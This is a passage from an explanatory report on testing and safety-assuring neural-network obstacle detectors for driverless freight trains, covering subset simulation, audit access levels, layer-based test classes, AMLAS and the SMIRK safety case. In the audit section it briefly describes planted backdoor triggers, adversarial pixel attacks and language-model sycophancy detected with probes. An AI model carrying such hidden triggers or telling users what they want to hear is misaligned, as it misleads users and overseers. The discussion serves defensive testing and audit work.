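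The number of failures a search finds depends heavily on how the tester searches. Downing and Bultan ran their tool for two hours around the same 1,000 digit images, with the same network and noise strength. It found 4,897 failures when it discarded images with impossible pixel values, and 10,798 when it moved those values to the nearest permitted one. They had also chosen the noise strength so that only about 2 per cent of the samples would fail, so the share of failures was partly their own choice.

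Such counts can still be useful for comparing networks under identical conditions, though they aren't evidence of how often a network would fail in use. With the better of the two settings, a second digit network failed only 554 times, which is good evidence that it tolerates this kind of noise better than the first.

To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs to know how often each failing image would occur under the operational profile. A search that starts from one photograph of a man in fog may produce 500 failures that are all slight variations on one scene, which may occur once in ten years or every morning in November. A tester who deliberately photographs too much snow can correct the result using the known share of snow on each line, as in the earlier example. The tester has no such proportion for a search that keeps whichever picture has the lowest obstacle probability.

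A search that finds no failures in 30,000 steps is equally hard to interpret, because the classifier may be good or the search may be bad. If the tester had instead run 30,000 independent, representative tests without a miss, they could calculate an upper confidence limit on the miss rate.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation uses a search to estimate a rate. It comes from structural engineering, where the failures of interest are too rare to sample directly, and *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces it to an older technique called multilevel splitting. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the idea with coin tosses. The probability of ten heads in a row is only 1 in 1,024, but it can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the ten individual heads, each of which is one half.

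For a classifier, the tester defines a series of regions F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ, each inside the one before. F₁ contains images that make the classifier slightly unsure, and Fₘ contains the failures. The probability of failure is

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the share of images in F₁ that also lie in F₂. Each factor is much larger than the final probability, so a modest number of images is enough to estimate it.

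Suppose a simulator produces pictures of people on the track according to the operational profile, and the classifier misses a person when the obstacle probability is below 0.5. The results might be as follows:

| Images drawn from | Obstacle probability below | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures of people | 0.95 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Pictures below 0.95 | 0.85 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Pictures below 0.85 | 0.70 | 100 of 1,000 |
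| Pictures below 0.70 | 0.50 (person missed) | 200 of 1,000 |

The estimated miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. To fill the second row, the tester keeps the 100 pictures below 0.95 and makes small random changes to them, rejecting any change that would take a picture back above 0.95. A further acceptance rule keeps the pictures in the proportions of the operational profile. The tester fills the later rows the same way.

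The whole procedure takes about 4,000 images. A random sample of that size would contain fewer than one miss on average. If the images in each row were independent, a random sample would need about 160,000 images to estimate the miss rate as precisely as this procedure does. The real reduction in images is smaller, because images made by changing the same original resemble one another.

*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) notes that subset simulation needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so it suits black-box testing. However, the output must be a number, because labels such as "obstacle" and "clear" can't define the intermediate regions the method uses. *SAFARI* (2022) applied subset simulation to slightly altered neural network inputs, but it measured the stability of the explanations for the networks' answers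 rather than of the answers themselves.

The method works best when the obstacle probability falls gradually as pictures get closer to causing a failure. A network that relies on orange vests might give 0.98 for nearly every picture of a person and 0.02 for a child in a grey coat. If the first 1,000 pictures include no such child, the search may move toward foggy pictures, find a different failure there, and never reach the grey coats. The estimated failure rate will then be too low. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) develops a variant for failures that lie in several separate regions, but a tester who uses it still cannot be certain of having found them all.

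Weijing Shi and colleagues proposed the approach for image classifiers, and called it subset sampling, to avoid having to test 10¹³ images. Peleska and colleagues reject the 10⁻¹² target that leads to that number. They also object that the method ignores the network's structure, so a tester cannot show that the images have exercised all the relevant nodes and connections.

The objection to the target does not affect the method itself. A tester hardly needs the method at a miss rate of 4 per cent, since 1,000 random images already contain about 40 misses. But it could save a great deal of testing for a detector working alone, with at most 1 miss in 10,000. As Peleska and colleagues acknowledge, the objection about structure applies equally to the Bremen calculation with 367,702 random images.

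### Natural variation and deliberate attack

A provoked failure can come from a natural condition, such as fog, low sun or a dirty lens, or from a change that someone would have to make on purpose. The hazard rate in ordinary operation depends on natural conditions, and a railway can estimate how often they occur. Deliberate changes have no such frequency, because an attacker can pick the one change in a million that works and use it every time. A claim that the detector withstands attack therefore has to cover the worst change an attacker could make, and an average over random changes does not support it.

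The red light that the classifier labeled green after one pixel was altered is strong evidence against a claim that the classifier resists attack. It adds little to an estimate of the hazard rate, because ordinary camera noise would rarely change that exact pixel to that exact value. However, a similar change occurs naturally when a camera pixel gets stuck at full brightness. The traffic-light images had 12,544 pixels, so a tester could set each one to white in turn and count how many of these defects change the label.

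Wicker and colleagues also showed that an altered picture of a traffic light still misled a network after they printed it and photographed it from several angles and distances. This counters the argument that a moving camera makes such attacks harmless. But an attacker on a railway would have to alter the scene in front of the train, not a picture of it. Wicker and colleagues concede that a real vehicle would also use other sensors.

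A classifier's resistance to small pixel changes is no evidence that it will work in bad weather. Fog, for example, alters almost every pixel, usually by far more than tests of small changes do. A railway that wants to claim both safe operation in fog and resistance to tampering needs to test for each separately.

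## The case for testers to see inside the network

A tester who has photographed thousands of encounters and then searched for failures in fog and snow has a long list of images and the classifier's answers. Some researchers think no such list is enough, because it does not show how the classifier reached its answers or what it would do with other images. Casper and colleagues make this argument about audits of AI systems in general, while Peleska and colleagues apply it to the obstacle detector on the freight train and propose a statistical test that uses the network's layers.

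Casper and colleagues take many of their examples from language models. They report that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced systems had received little more than black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms by black-box methods for companies and regulators, rejects all five limitations that Casper and colleagues list. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she accepts three of them as facts but denies that they are flaws.

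### Five limitations of black-box audits

Testers who choose inputs by rules of thumb can miss unusual failures. Casper and colleagues give the example of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants during training. A small yellow sticker in the picture, for instance, could make the detector answer "clear" every time. A tester who does not know about the sticker has almost no chance of including it in a test. O'Neil replies that she does not need rules of thumb, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how a system treated real people. She considers understanding an algorithm an unattainable goal, since even its programmers do not really understand it.

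Her reply works for a system that has already made many decisions about the people in question, but a new obstacle detector has made none. The railway could run it on old film from trains with drivers, but if a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, 100,000 hours of film contain only about 100 obstacles. In the earlier example, 20 in 10,000 obstacles were people in snow at dusk, so the film would probably contain none. The film would be much better evidence about false alarms, because it shows mostly empty track.

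Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. A train's obstacle detector might consist of a network and a filter that raises the alarm only after the network has detected an obstacle in ten consecutive frames. If the train passes a test dummy without an alarm, the tester cannot tell whether the network missed the dummy or the filter suppressed the detection. O'Neil agrees, but she thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong and leave the people who repair the system to find out where. In her view, an auditor who shows that an algorithm treats Black patients badly has done the job.

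This reply holds on the railway when the detector fails a test, because an assessor can refuse a detector that misses people without knowing why it misses them. The reply is weaker when the detector passes, because the assessor then has to judge conditions that the test did not include. Someone who knows about the filter would ask for a test in which a person steps out from behind a signal cabinet, which leaves little time to get ten frames in a row. Someone who sees only the outputs may not think of that test.

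Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead because they depend on the inputs the auditor chose. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. O'Neil does not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. For the train, by contrast, Peleska and colleagues want evidence that the network gives correct answers for the correct reasons, meaning that the part of the image that led to the answer shows the obstacle.

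O'Neil's position resembles that of the advocates of measurement, who consider a shortcut harmless if it causes no missed obstacles. That position holds only if the battery includes the conditions in which the shortcut fails. Discrimination auditors have a good idea which groups to compare because laws name characteristics such as race and sex, but no law lists the clothes, postures and lighting that could confuse an obstacle detector. If nobody thought to include grey coats in the battery, the detector that relies on orange vests would pass.

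Both sides agree that black-box explanations are unreliable. An auditor produces one by altering parts of an input and inferring from the changes in output which part mattered, but this often fails to identify the true cause. Casper and colleagues therefore want explanations based on the network's internals, partly because people in the EU may have a right to an explanation when an automated decision harms them. O'Neil considers explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense and advises auditors to test for harm instead. A person on the track needs the train to brake more than they need an explanation, but even a doubtful explanation can suggest what to test next. A railway with few obstacle images needs such hints more than an auditor with years of records does.

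The last limitation concerns repairs. A black-box tester can give the supplier the failures it finds as new training examples, but retraining on them may leave the cause in place or create new faults. O'Neil leaves this problem to engineers, and adds that an auditor also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest and might report only the fixable ones. Her division of labour suits a railway well, because the supplier has the weights and can diagnose the fault itself. The assessor must still decide whether the repair worked. Casper and colleagues point out that this is easier with the old and new weights and the data used for the repair.

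A reader of O'Neil's post worried that passing a test without fixing the underlying fault could lead to catastrophe where the stakes are high. A reply recommended constant monitoring, which every system needs whether or not anyone thinks they understand it. Monitoring soon reveals errors that happen every day, but a driverless train has nobody on board to notice when the detector misses a person, so the error may go unrecorded until it causes an accident.

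### What access to the weights would add

A black-box tester can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can by itself rule out other failures. Casper and colleagues hope that a tester who understands the calculations inside a network could find evidence that a particular kind of failure is absent.

They illustrate this with sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor may suspect that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Comparing answers can reveal a difference on the questions tested, but cannot rule one out on other questions. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict the user's politics from them. If this proves impossible, the model is very unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics.

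A tester could use a probe for the orange vests in the same way. If the activations contain no trace of whether a person is wearing orange, the network cannot be relying on the vest. Finding a trace would prove little, because a network can register a colour without using it in its answer. The tester also has to suspect the vests before training a probe for them.

Access to the weights also speeds up the search for failures. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box searches as indirect versions of the white-box calculation. Some estimate its result from many queries. In others, the tester builds a misleading image using a different network, whose weights they do have, and then tries it on the target. These images often fool the target too, so a black-box tester can gain some of the advantage of having the weights without the supplier's help.

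A white-box tester can also alter the activations in a middle layer instead of the pixels. These activations represent more abstract features, which makes some failures easier to find, and the calculation is shorter because it does not have to go back to the image. According to Casper and colleagues, several studies of image networks found that resistance to such changes was a good sign of resistance to altered images. However, a combination of activations that makes the detector fail may not correspond to any picture a camera could take, so the tester would have to find a real picture that produces it before counting the result as a missed obstacle.

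Casper and colleagues also recommend retraining a network slightly to see whether abilities that its developer tried to remove come back. This matters for a language model that has learned how to do something illegal, but matters little for a detector that answers only "obstacle" or "clear". Studying a network's internal features is more relevant here, and researchers have used this method to find features that a network had learned from spurious correlations. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to extend a thorough analysis from simple tasks to large networks.

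### What the development records would add

A supplier also has records that an assessor can use without the weights, such as the training images, the program code, the documentation and the results of its own tests. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It would be the quickest remedy for the problem with the orange vests. An assessor who looked through the training images would see that everyone on the track was wearing a vest, and could order a black-box test with people in grey coats.

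Outside researchers who searched widely used training sets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. The supplier's own test results are useful too. If an assessor learns that the detector was tested thoroughly in rain but not in snow, they can use the available images to test it in snow. Casper and colleagues also expect developers who must document their decisions to take fewer risks.

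The records also have limits. A person looking through the training images will notice orange vests more readily than a faint pattern that one camera leaves in every picture it takes. Testers also cannot tell from the records which of several possible rules the finished network learned.

Suppliers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors send their analyses to the supplier's server, which runs them on the network and returns only the results. They call this "de facto white-box" access. It needs careful design, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some results that look harmless. Auditors could also work on the supplier's premises, as the more than 300 inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already accept confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest,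 which Casper and colleagues see as a model.

### Images that differ only to people

Peleska and colleagues want to see inside the network for a statistical reason. Calculations like their own, which involves 367,702 images, assume that the samples are independent. A tester tries to ensure this by photographing different people in different clothes, places and weather, but the network may process all these images in the same way. If it recognises people by an upright shape between the rails, 10,000 photographs of people standing on the track exercise the same small part of the network. They provide no evidence about whether it would recognise a person lying across the rails. Peleska and colleagues conclude that a purely statistical test cannot show that the tester has exercised the whole network.

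This objection matters most when testers choose the images themselves. If they instead draw encounters at random from the operational profile, the results are independent however the network groups the images, and the upper confidence limit is valid. Images of a kind that never came up in a large random sample will also be rare in service. But testers have to stage most encounters, and they choose those images according to a human idea of variety. A limit calculated from such images may be much too low.

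### Sorting images by the network's layers

The remedy is to sort images by how the network treats them. Peleska and colleagues start from the final probabilities. The network gives one probability for each type of obstacle and one for "no obstacle", and answers "no obstacle" if that last probability is the largest. They express this rule as a single number:

Ω = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pₖ), summed over the obstacle types i = 1 to k − 1

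Here pᵢ is the probability of obstacle type i, and pₖ is the probability of "no obstacle". Ω is zero exactly when the answer is "no obstacle". If the probabilities are 0.5 for a person, 0.2 for a tree and 0.3 for no obstacle, Ω is 0.2 and the train brakes. If those probabilities are instead 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45, Ω is 0 and the train carries on, even though the two obstacle probabilities add up to 0.55.

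The tester next works out which small changes to an image leave the output the same. Each layer is a mathematical function, and its derivatives measure how much each output value changes when an input value changes slightly. A few functions have kinks where the derivative does not exist, but these are isolated enough not to upset the method. The derivatives of one layer form a table called a Jacobian matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers shows how the final output f depends on every pixel:

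∇f(x₀)ᵀ = ∇hₙ(xₙ₋₁)ᵀ × Jₙ₋₁(xₙ₋₂) × … × J₁(x₀)

In this formula, x₀ is the image, xᵢ stands for the values after layer i, Jᵢ is the Jacobian matrix of layer i, and hₙ is the function of the last layer.

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Unless all the derivatives of the output with respect to these values are zero, the output changes in one direction and, for very small steps, stays the same in the 783 directions at right angles to it. By taking many small steps in those directions and recalculating the derivatives each time, the tester can follow a path along which the output never changes. Peleska and colleagues call this path a null curve. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if a null curve connects them.

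The idea comes from Benfenati and Marta, who applied advanced geometry to networks for physical problems and for sorting points in a plane. Peleska and colleagues replaced the geometry with ordinary calculus and adapted the method to image classifiers. The resulting classes are analogous to the paths through an ordinary program's code. The freight train's detector also has a second channel that can use conventional image processing. For that channel, Peleska and colleagues define a class as all the images that follow the same path through the software.

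Images that get the same answer from the network can fall into several classes. Suppose the network recognises both a standing person and a person lying across the rails, but every gradual change from one image to the other passes through images that it labels "clear". The two images then belong to separate classes, and a tester who has tried only standing people has missed the second class.

A tester cannot tell from the layers alone which answers are correct, and so also needs labels. For example, a picture of empty track and a picture of a person barely visible in fog may both produce the answer "clear", and a null curve may connect them. Peleska and colleagues distinguish classes by whether the network identifies the obstacles correctly, misses them, mistakes one obstacle for another, or reports an obstacle on an empty track. Missed obstacles are the safety concern, because a train that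 mistakes a person for a tree will still brake.

### From classes to an upper confidence limit

The tester does not have to find all the classes before starting the statistical test. Peleska and colleagues identify them as the test images come in, and estimate the probability of a missed obstacle as

p = p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵣ + pᵤ

The terms p₁ to pᵣ are the probabilities that an image belongs to each of the r known classes of missed obstacles. The last term, pᵤ, is the probability that an image belongs to an undiscovered class. Peleska and colleagues assume that the network would miss every obstacle in such a class, so the estimate is conservative.

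They test the network on several batches of independently chosen images. Each batch must be large enough to contain at least one image from every known class. Gleirscher and colleagues based an early version of the test on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of picture cards. For 200 equally common classes, the average is

200 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200) ≈ 1,176 images

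In practice, some classes are rarer than others, and the rarest largely determines the size of the batch. If a class accounts for 1 image in 2,000, a tester needs 2,000 images on average to see it once, and about 9,200 to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing it. A known class that accounts for one image in a million would require batches of several million images.

To estimate pᵤ, Peleska and colleagues add an imaginary class and calculate the probability that every batch would have missed it. The more images there are, the rarer a class must be to be missed. If 100,000 further images reveal no new class, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 3 in 100,000 for the combined probability of all undiscovered classes.

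Each batch yields its own estimate of the known miss rate, and the spread between the batches shows how uncertain their average is. Peleska and colleagues take the upper confidence limit from Student's t-distribution, which statisticians use when they have to estimate the spread from a small number of results. In its usual form, the limit is

p̄ + t × s/√m

where p̄ is the average of the m estimates and s is their standard deviation. Suppose ten batches of 10,000 images give an average of 0.0035 and a standard deviation of 0.0006. For 95 per cent confidence and ten batches, t is 1.833, and the limit comes to about 0.0038. Adding 0.00003 for undiscovered classes hardly changes it.

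A black-box tester who counted 350 misses in the same 100,000 images would also get an upper limit of about 0.0038. Sorting the images therefore does not improve the figure in this example, but it does show that the test reached every known class, and it lets the supplier see which classes contain the misses. Using the t-distribution also assumes that the batch results are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful if the misses come from classes that appear only once or twice in each batch.

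Staged images are also a problem for the sorted test, because the tester can discover a class only with an image that belongs to it. If everyone in the photographs wears an orange vest, people in grey coats remain in an undiscovered class, and the calculated pᵤ will be far too small because the images did not come from the operational profile.

### Handwritten digits and invented classes

No public collection of railway obstacle images existed when Peleska and colleagues wrote their report in 2023. They tried out their layer analysis on a network trained with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their numerical example of the statistical test uses invented classes, so it shows how to do the calculation but provides no evidence of how many classes a real obstacle detector has or how rare they are.

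Peleska and colleagues planned to apply the method to railway images once more data became available. Collections such as RailGoerl24 have since made a first attempt possible, at least for people on the track. Image size could be a difficulty, because a colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, compared with 784 for an image of a digit. Peleska and colleagues argue that the digit images were enough to show that the method can handle image spaces with many dimensions and the usual types of layer.

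Retraining adds to the work because it changes the null curves, so the tester has to sort the images again. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that the test takes considerable effort and that the tester must repeat it whenever the network misses too many obstacles and has to be retrained. They advise checking beforehand whether small changes to an image alter the network's classification, so that this fault does not emerge halfway through the batches.

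They call their method a grey-box test, although the derivatives depend on every weight in the network. A supplier that refuses to hand over the weights could still allow the test through the remote access that Casper and colleagues propose. The assessor's program would run on the supplier's server and return only each image's class.

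## The case for judging the whole system

In the example with sorted images, the upper limit on the detector's miss rate was 0.38 per cent. A railway cannot tell from that figure whether its train is safe. Suppose the classifier recognises people up to 300 metres away and the train brakes at 0.5 m/s². It needs about 280 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but about 1,100 metres from 120 km/h. With the same network and the same miss rate, the train could stop in time for a person on the track at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

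Many safety engineers therefore hold that a classifier is never safe or unsafe by itself. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) consider safety meaningful only within a particular system and its surroundings. The safety requirements for a network that looks for cancer in X-ray images, for example, depend on how closely a doctor checks its results.

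The same error can be a nuisance in one system and a danger in another. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents an emergency brake for cars that reacts to pedestrians. The driver can still brake if the camera misses someone, but cannot prevent the car from braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, which can kill someone. On the driverless freight train, nobody can brake if the system misses a person, while a false alarm only delays the train. An alarm threshold that suits the car may therefore be too high for the train.

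Parts of a system can also interfere with one another. The filter in the earlier example, which waits for ten consecutive detections, could delay the alarm too long even if the network is good. Bensalem and colleagues want engineers to analyse the whole system as well as the learned component, because engineers who analyse only the component can miss such interactions.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

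A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For instance, a supplier may claim that its detector reports people in falling snow, and offer 2,000 staged encounters with seven misses as evidence. In the argument, the supplier has to explain why dummies on a test track resemble people on the mountain line, who checked the labels, and how it knows that the network on the train is the one the testers used. An assessor who rejects one of these explanations can still accept the result as true of the test track, but it no longer supports a claim about the line.

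Hawkins and colleagues diagram their claims in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim branches into the smaller claims that support it, until every branch ends in evidence. Separate symbols mark assumptions and justifications. The diagram helps an assessor find claims that lack evidence, but it does not supply that evidence.

### From the top hazard to the classifier

Peleska and colleagues identify five hazards that arise when a train has no driver or other staff: undetected obstacles, wrong information about the train's position, movement while passengers are boarding, overlooked signals, and unnoticed faults in the train. The obstacle detector's top hazard is a false negative, and the top claim of its safety case is that false negatives occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour within the operational design domain.

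The detector reports to a central control computer. If the obstacle is still far away, the computer at first only slows the train, in case the obstacle moves. The computer follows fixed rules, so engineers can verify it under existing railway standards. Among the safety-critical functions, Peleska and colleagues use machine learning only for perception, so a much smaller part of the train needs a new kind of safety argument.

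The requirement could then be that, in every kind of weather and location within the design domain, the classifier reports at least 96 per cent of obstacles on the train's own track while the train can still stop. The permitted 4 per cent failure rate comes from the multi-channel Bremen design. The table lists some of the claims that this part of the safety case needs.

| Claim | Main evidence | Contribution of black-box tests |
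|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every relevant hazard | Hazard analysis, accident records, expert review | A surprising failure may expose a gap |
| The train brakes correctly after a report | Software verification, braking tests | None from tests of the classifier |
| The classifier misses at most 4 per cent of obstacles | Independent test encounters | Main evidence |
| The limit holds in each kind of weather and location | Separate results for each condition | Main evidence for the conditions tested |
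| The test encounters resemble those on the line | Operating records, site surveys | None |
| The training data are suitable | Data records, inspection of images and labels | Failures may point to missing data |
| The network in service is the one tested | Version records | Repeated tests after each change |

Black-box tests cannot show that the requirements are complete, because testers usually derive the tests from the requirements. Borg and colleagues, for example, required their car to detect pedestrians only if they were upright. If a railway copied that requirement, a classifier that missed everyone lying across the rails could pass every test.

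A good test result is also weak evidence about the training data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network for predicting acute kidney failure that was trained on data from patients of whom 93.6 per cent were men. If the test patients come from the same hospitals, they will be mostly men too, and the network can score well even if it does badly on women. Labels cause similar problems. In a study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model's error rate fell by a relative 30 per cent when three specialists settled each label by discussion rather than by majority vote.

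Finally, test results can become outdated, for example when a new footpath beside the line brings more children near the track. The safety case therefore has to name the changes that require new tests and the people responsible for noticing those changes.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It has six stages and calls for 34 documents or other items. Developers carry out the stages alongside their normal work, and may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

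The AMLAS process begins with deciding which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. Other components or a human supervisor may reduce what is required of it. At this stage AMLAS assumes that the system's requirements are correct, which must be proved in the safety case for the whole system. If the railway had set the wrong braking distance, an AMLAS case for the train's classifier would do little to show that the train was safe.

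In the second stage, developers turn these requirements into measurable ones. "Identify pedestrians" might become a rule that the box the network draws around a person must be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Hawkins and colleagues always ask for requirements on both performance and robustness, which is the ability to cope with inputs somewhat different from the training data. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely.

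The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A railway might require images from the height of the train's camera, in every kind of light in the design domain, with correctly placed labels and enough examples of each type of obstacle. The developers divide the data into one set for building the network, another for their own tests, and a third that they never see. In the fourth stage, they train the network, record their choices and test it themselves.

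Other people carry out the fifth stage, verification, using the third data set. They may test the network, prove some of its properties mathematically, or do both. Hawkins and colleagues ask these verifiers to show that they have covered the relevant kinds of variation and their combinations, such as snow together with darkness, and see little practical use in proofs that cover only tiny changes to the pixels of one image.

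In the last stage, engineers install the network in the complete system, test it in realistic scenarios and log its erroneous behaviour. A tester without the weights could supply all the test evidence for the fifth stage. But the third and fourth stages depend on the supplier's data and development records, so a railway with only black-box access could not complete an AMLAS case by itself.

### An emergency brake in a simulator

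Borg and colleagues followed all six stages of AMLAS for SMIRK, their pedestrian emergency brake, and believed they were the first to do so without the involvement of AMLAS's inventors. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a "safety cage" compares the image with the training data and can overrule the network to stop the car from braking for things that are not people.

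The design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A program generated the data by moving eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, with different speeds, directions and distances. It also moved five simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, through 20 scenarios each. The developers trained the network on three of the figures and used two more for their own tests. They reserved the other three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for verification led by engineers from another company. The 208,884 verification images came from only 1,888 scenarios, so many were nearly identical.

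| Result on the verification images | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone produced too many false positives. The safety cage solved that problem but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Testing only the network would have understated the complete component's miss rate by a factor of about eighteen.

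Borg and colleagues then tested the whole braking system, SMIRK, in 38 simulated drives, and repeated them with speeds, distances and other values changed by up to 10 per cent. In the original drives, the car braked for all 25 pedestrians and for none of the 13 shapes, but it still hit two of the pedestrians. One of the two ran towards the car from 20 metres away and was hit at almost the car's full speed of 16 metres per second. The network made no mistake in either drive, as it recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame. Both drives pass the written test criterion, which only requires SMIRK to start braking.

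Some errors in the image tests were harmless on the road. The testers counted a detection as a false positive if the network's box around a pedestrian overlapped too little with the correct one, even when braking would have been correct. These cases and the two collisions are strong evidence for judging the whole system, because the network's error rate did not include the collisions or distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones.

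The published safety case also lists weaknesses. Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it, so the network's images included very few objects other than people. All pedestrians had the same radar echo. The safety cage was unreliable at close range, so Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. With the cage, the component also missed about 22 per cent of pedestrians who were only partly in view. The team believes that the requirements would carry over to a real car, but expects the work on data and deployment to change most.

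### What the standards ask for

To fill the gap in the European railway standards, Peleska and colleagues turned to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case. Applicants must identify the hazards that arise from autonomy, describe the design domain, and explain how each step from sensing to braking contributes to the hazards. They must also show how they control the hazards in each situation under the relevant environmental conditions. A single average miss rate would not show this for the train, so the railway would need results for subgroups such as people in snow at dusk.

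UL 4600 does not set numerical targets for the railway safety levels, so Peleska and colleagues took targets from railway research. They concluded that driverless freight and metro trains could gain approval under UL 4600 together with the existing railway standards, but considered this infeasible for driverless high-speed passenger trains. Their analysis was a thought experiment, and no fully driverless train for open lines had received full approval when they wrote.

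ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that Borg and colleagues used in draft form, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot make out a person in fog. Under the standard, developers first test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. This requires some evidence of coverage, but each organisation has to decide how to collect it and argue that it is enough. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so a safety case based on it alone would not address tampering with a signpost or the camera.

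*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as the agency's first usable guidance on safety-related machine learning. The guidance covered Level 1 applications, in which the system assists a human, so a freight train with nobody on board would need guidance beyond Level 1.

Bensalem and colleagues concluded in 2023 that standards and guidelines offered only high-level principles and did not specify methods. A railway that wants results for particular subgroups, or access to the weights, should therefore require them in its contract with the supplier.

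### Looking only for evidence of safety

People who write a safety case have to argue that a system is safe, and they often work for the company that wants to sell it. They may be tempted to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough, or to explain away an awkward result that an outsider would take seriously. The length of a safety case makes these problems harder to spot, and SMIRK's is large even though it covers a simple country road.

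SMIRK illustrates the danger, although its developers published their data and had no product to sell. One requirement is that, in at least 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive frames, the component must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. The results table allows failures in 3 per cent of sequences instead of 1 per cent. With the safety cage, the component failed in 2.3 per cent, so it met the limit in the table but not the requirement as written. SMIRK was nevertheless verified as meeting all its requirements.

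The subgroup results suggest that the component missed men too often. Borg and colleagues looked closely at children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found that the results for children met the limits. But 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses that the safety cage caused involved men, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. The three human figures went through the same scenarios, so the worker should account for about a third of the 92,592 images in that range. The component would then have missed him in more than 8 per cent of them, compared with a limit of 7 per cent and an average of 3.2 per cent. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, which may be why the cage rejected him. The same fault would endanger track workers on a railway.

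Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can catch such errors. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for more critical systems, if necessary through separate organisations. SMIRK's verifiers worked for a different company from the developers but belonged to the same project, and this degree of independence was not enough to catch the errors. An assessor from outside the project should compare the results with the original requirements and choose some of the subgroups.

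Reviewers can also estimate how many faults they have overlooked. Borg and colleagues had several people read the requirements separately, then used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults remained. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's faults, so has probably found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

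Another reply is to include doubts in the case. Hawkins and colleagues require each argument to state its assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties. An assessor could also ask the supplier to name a result that would refute each claim, and to show how thoroughly it searched for one. For example, a higher miss rate for people in grey coats than for people in orange vests would refute the claim that clothing does not affect detection. Tests built to provoke failures are well suited to this search. Borg and colleagues used a fixed set of scenarios to test SMIRK, but recommend automated searches to find weaknesses.

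Outsiders can check SMIRK's figures because Borg and colleagues published the program, the test results and 185 gigabytes of images. Commercial suppliers have reasons not to do the same. SMIRK is a demonstration that will only run in a simulator, but its industrial partners were still so worried about liability that the project removed most traces of who had contributed what.

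## Can black-box tests reveal a spurious correlation nobody suspected?

Suppose a supplier films its obstacles mostly in sunshine, so 95 per cent of those in the test set cast a shadow on the track. The detector has learned to rely on the shadow. It finds 99 per cent of the obstacles that cast one, but only 30 per cent of the others. Its overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.0445

or 4.45 per cent, a little more than the 4 per cent that the Bremen design allows. An assessor might conclude that the detector needs only a slight improvement. On a cloudier line, where half the obstacles cast no shadow, the same detector has a miss rate of

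0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.355

or 35.5 per cent.

### Why ordinary test sets miss shortcuts

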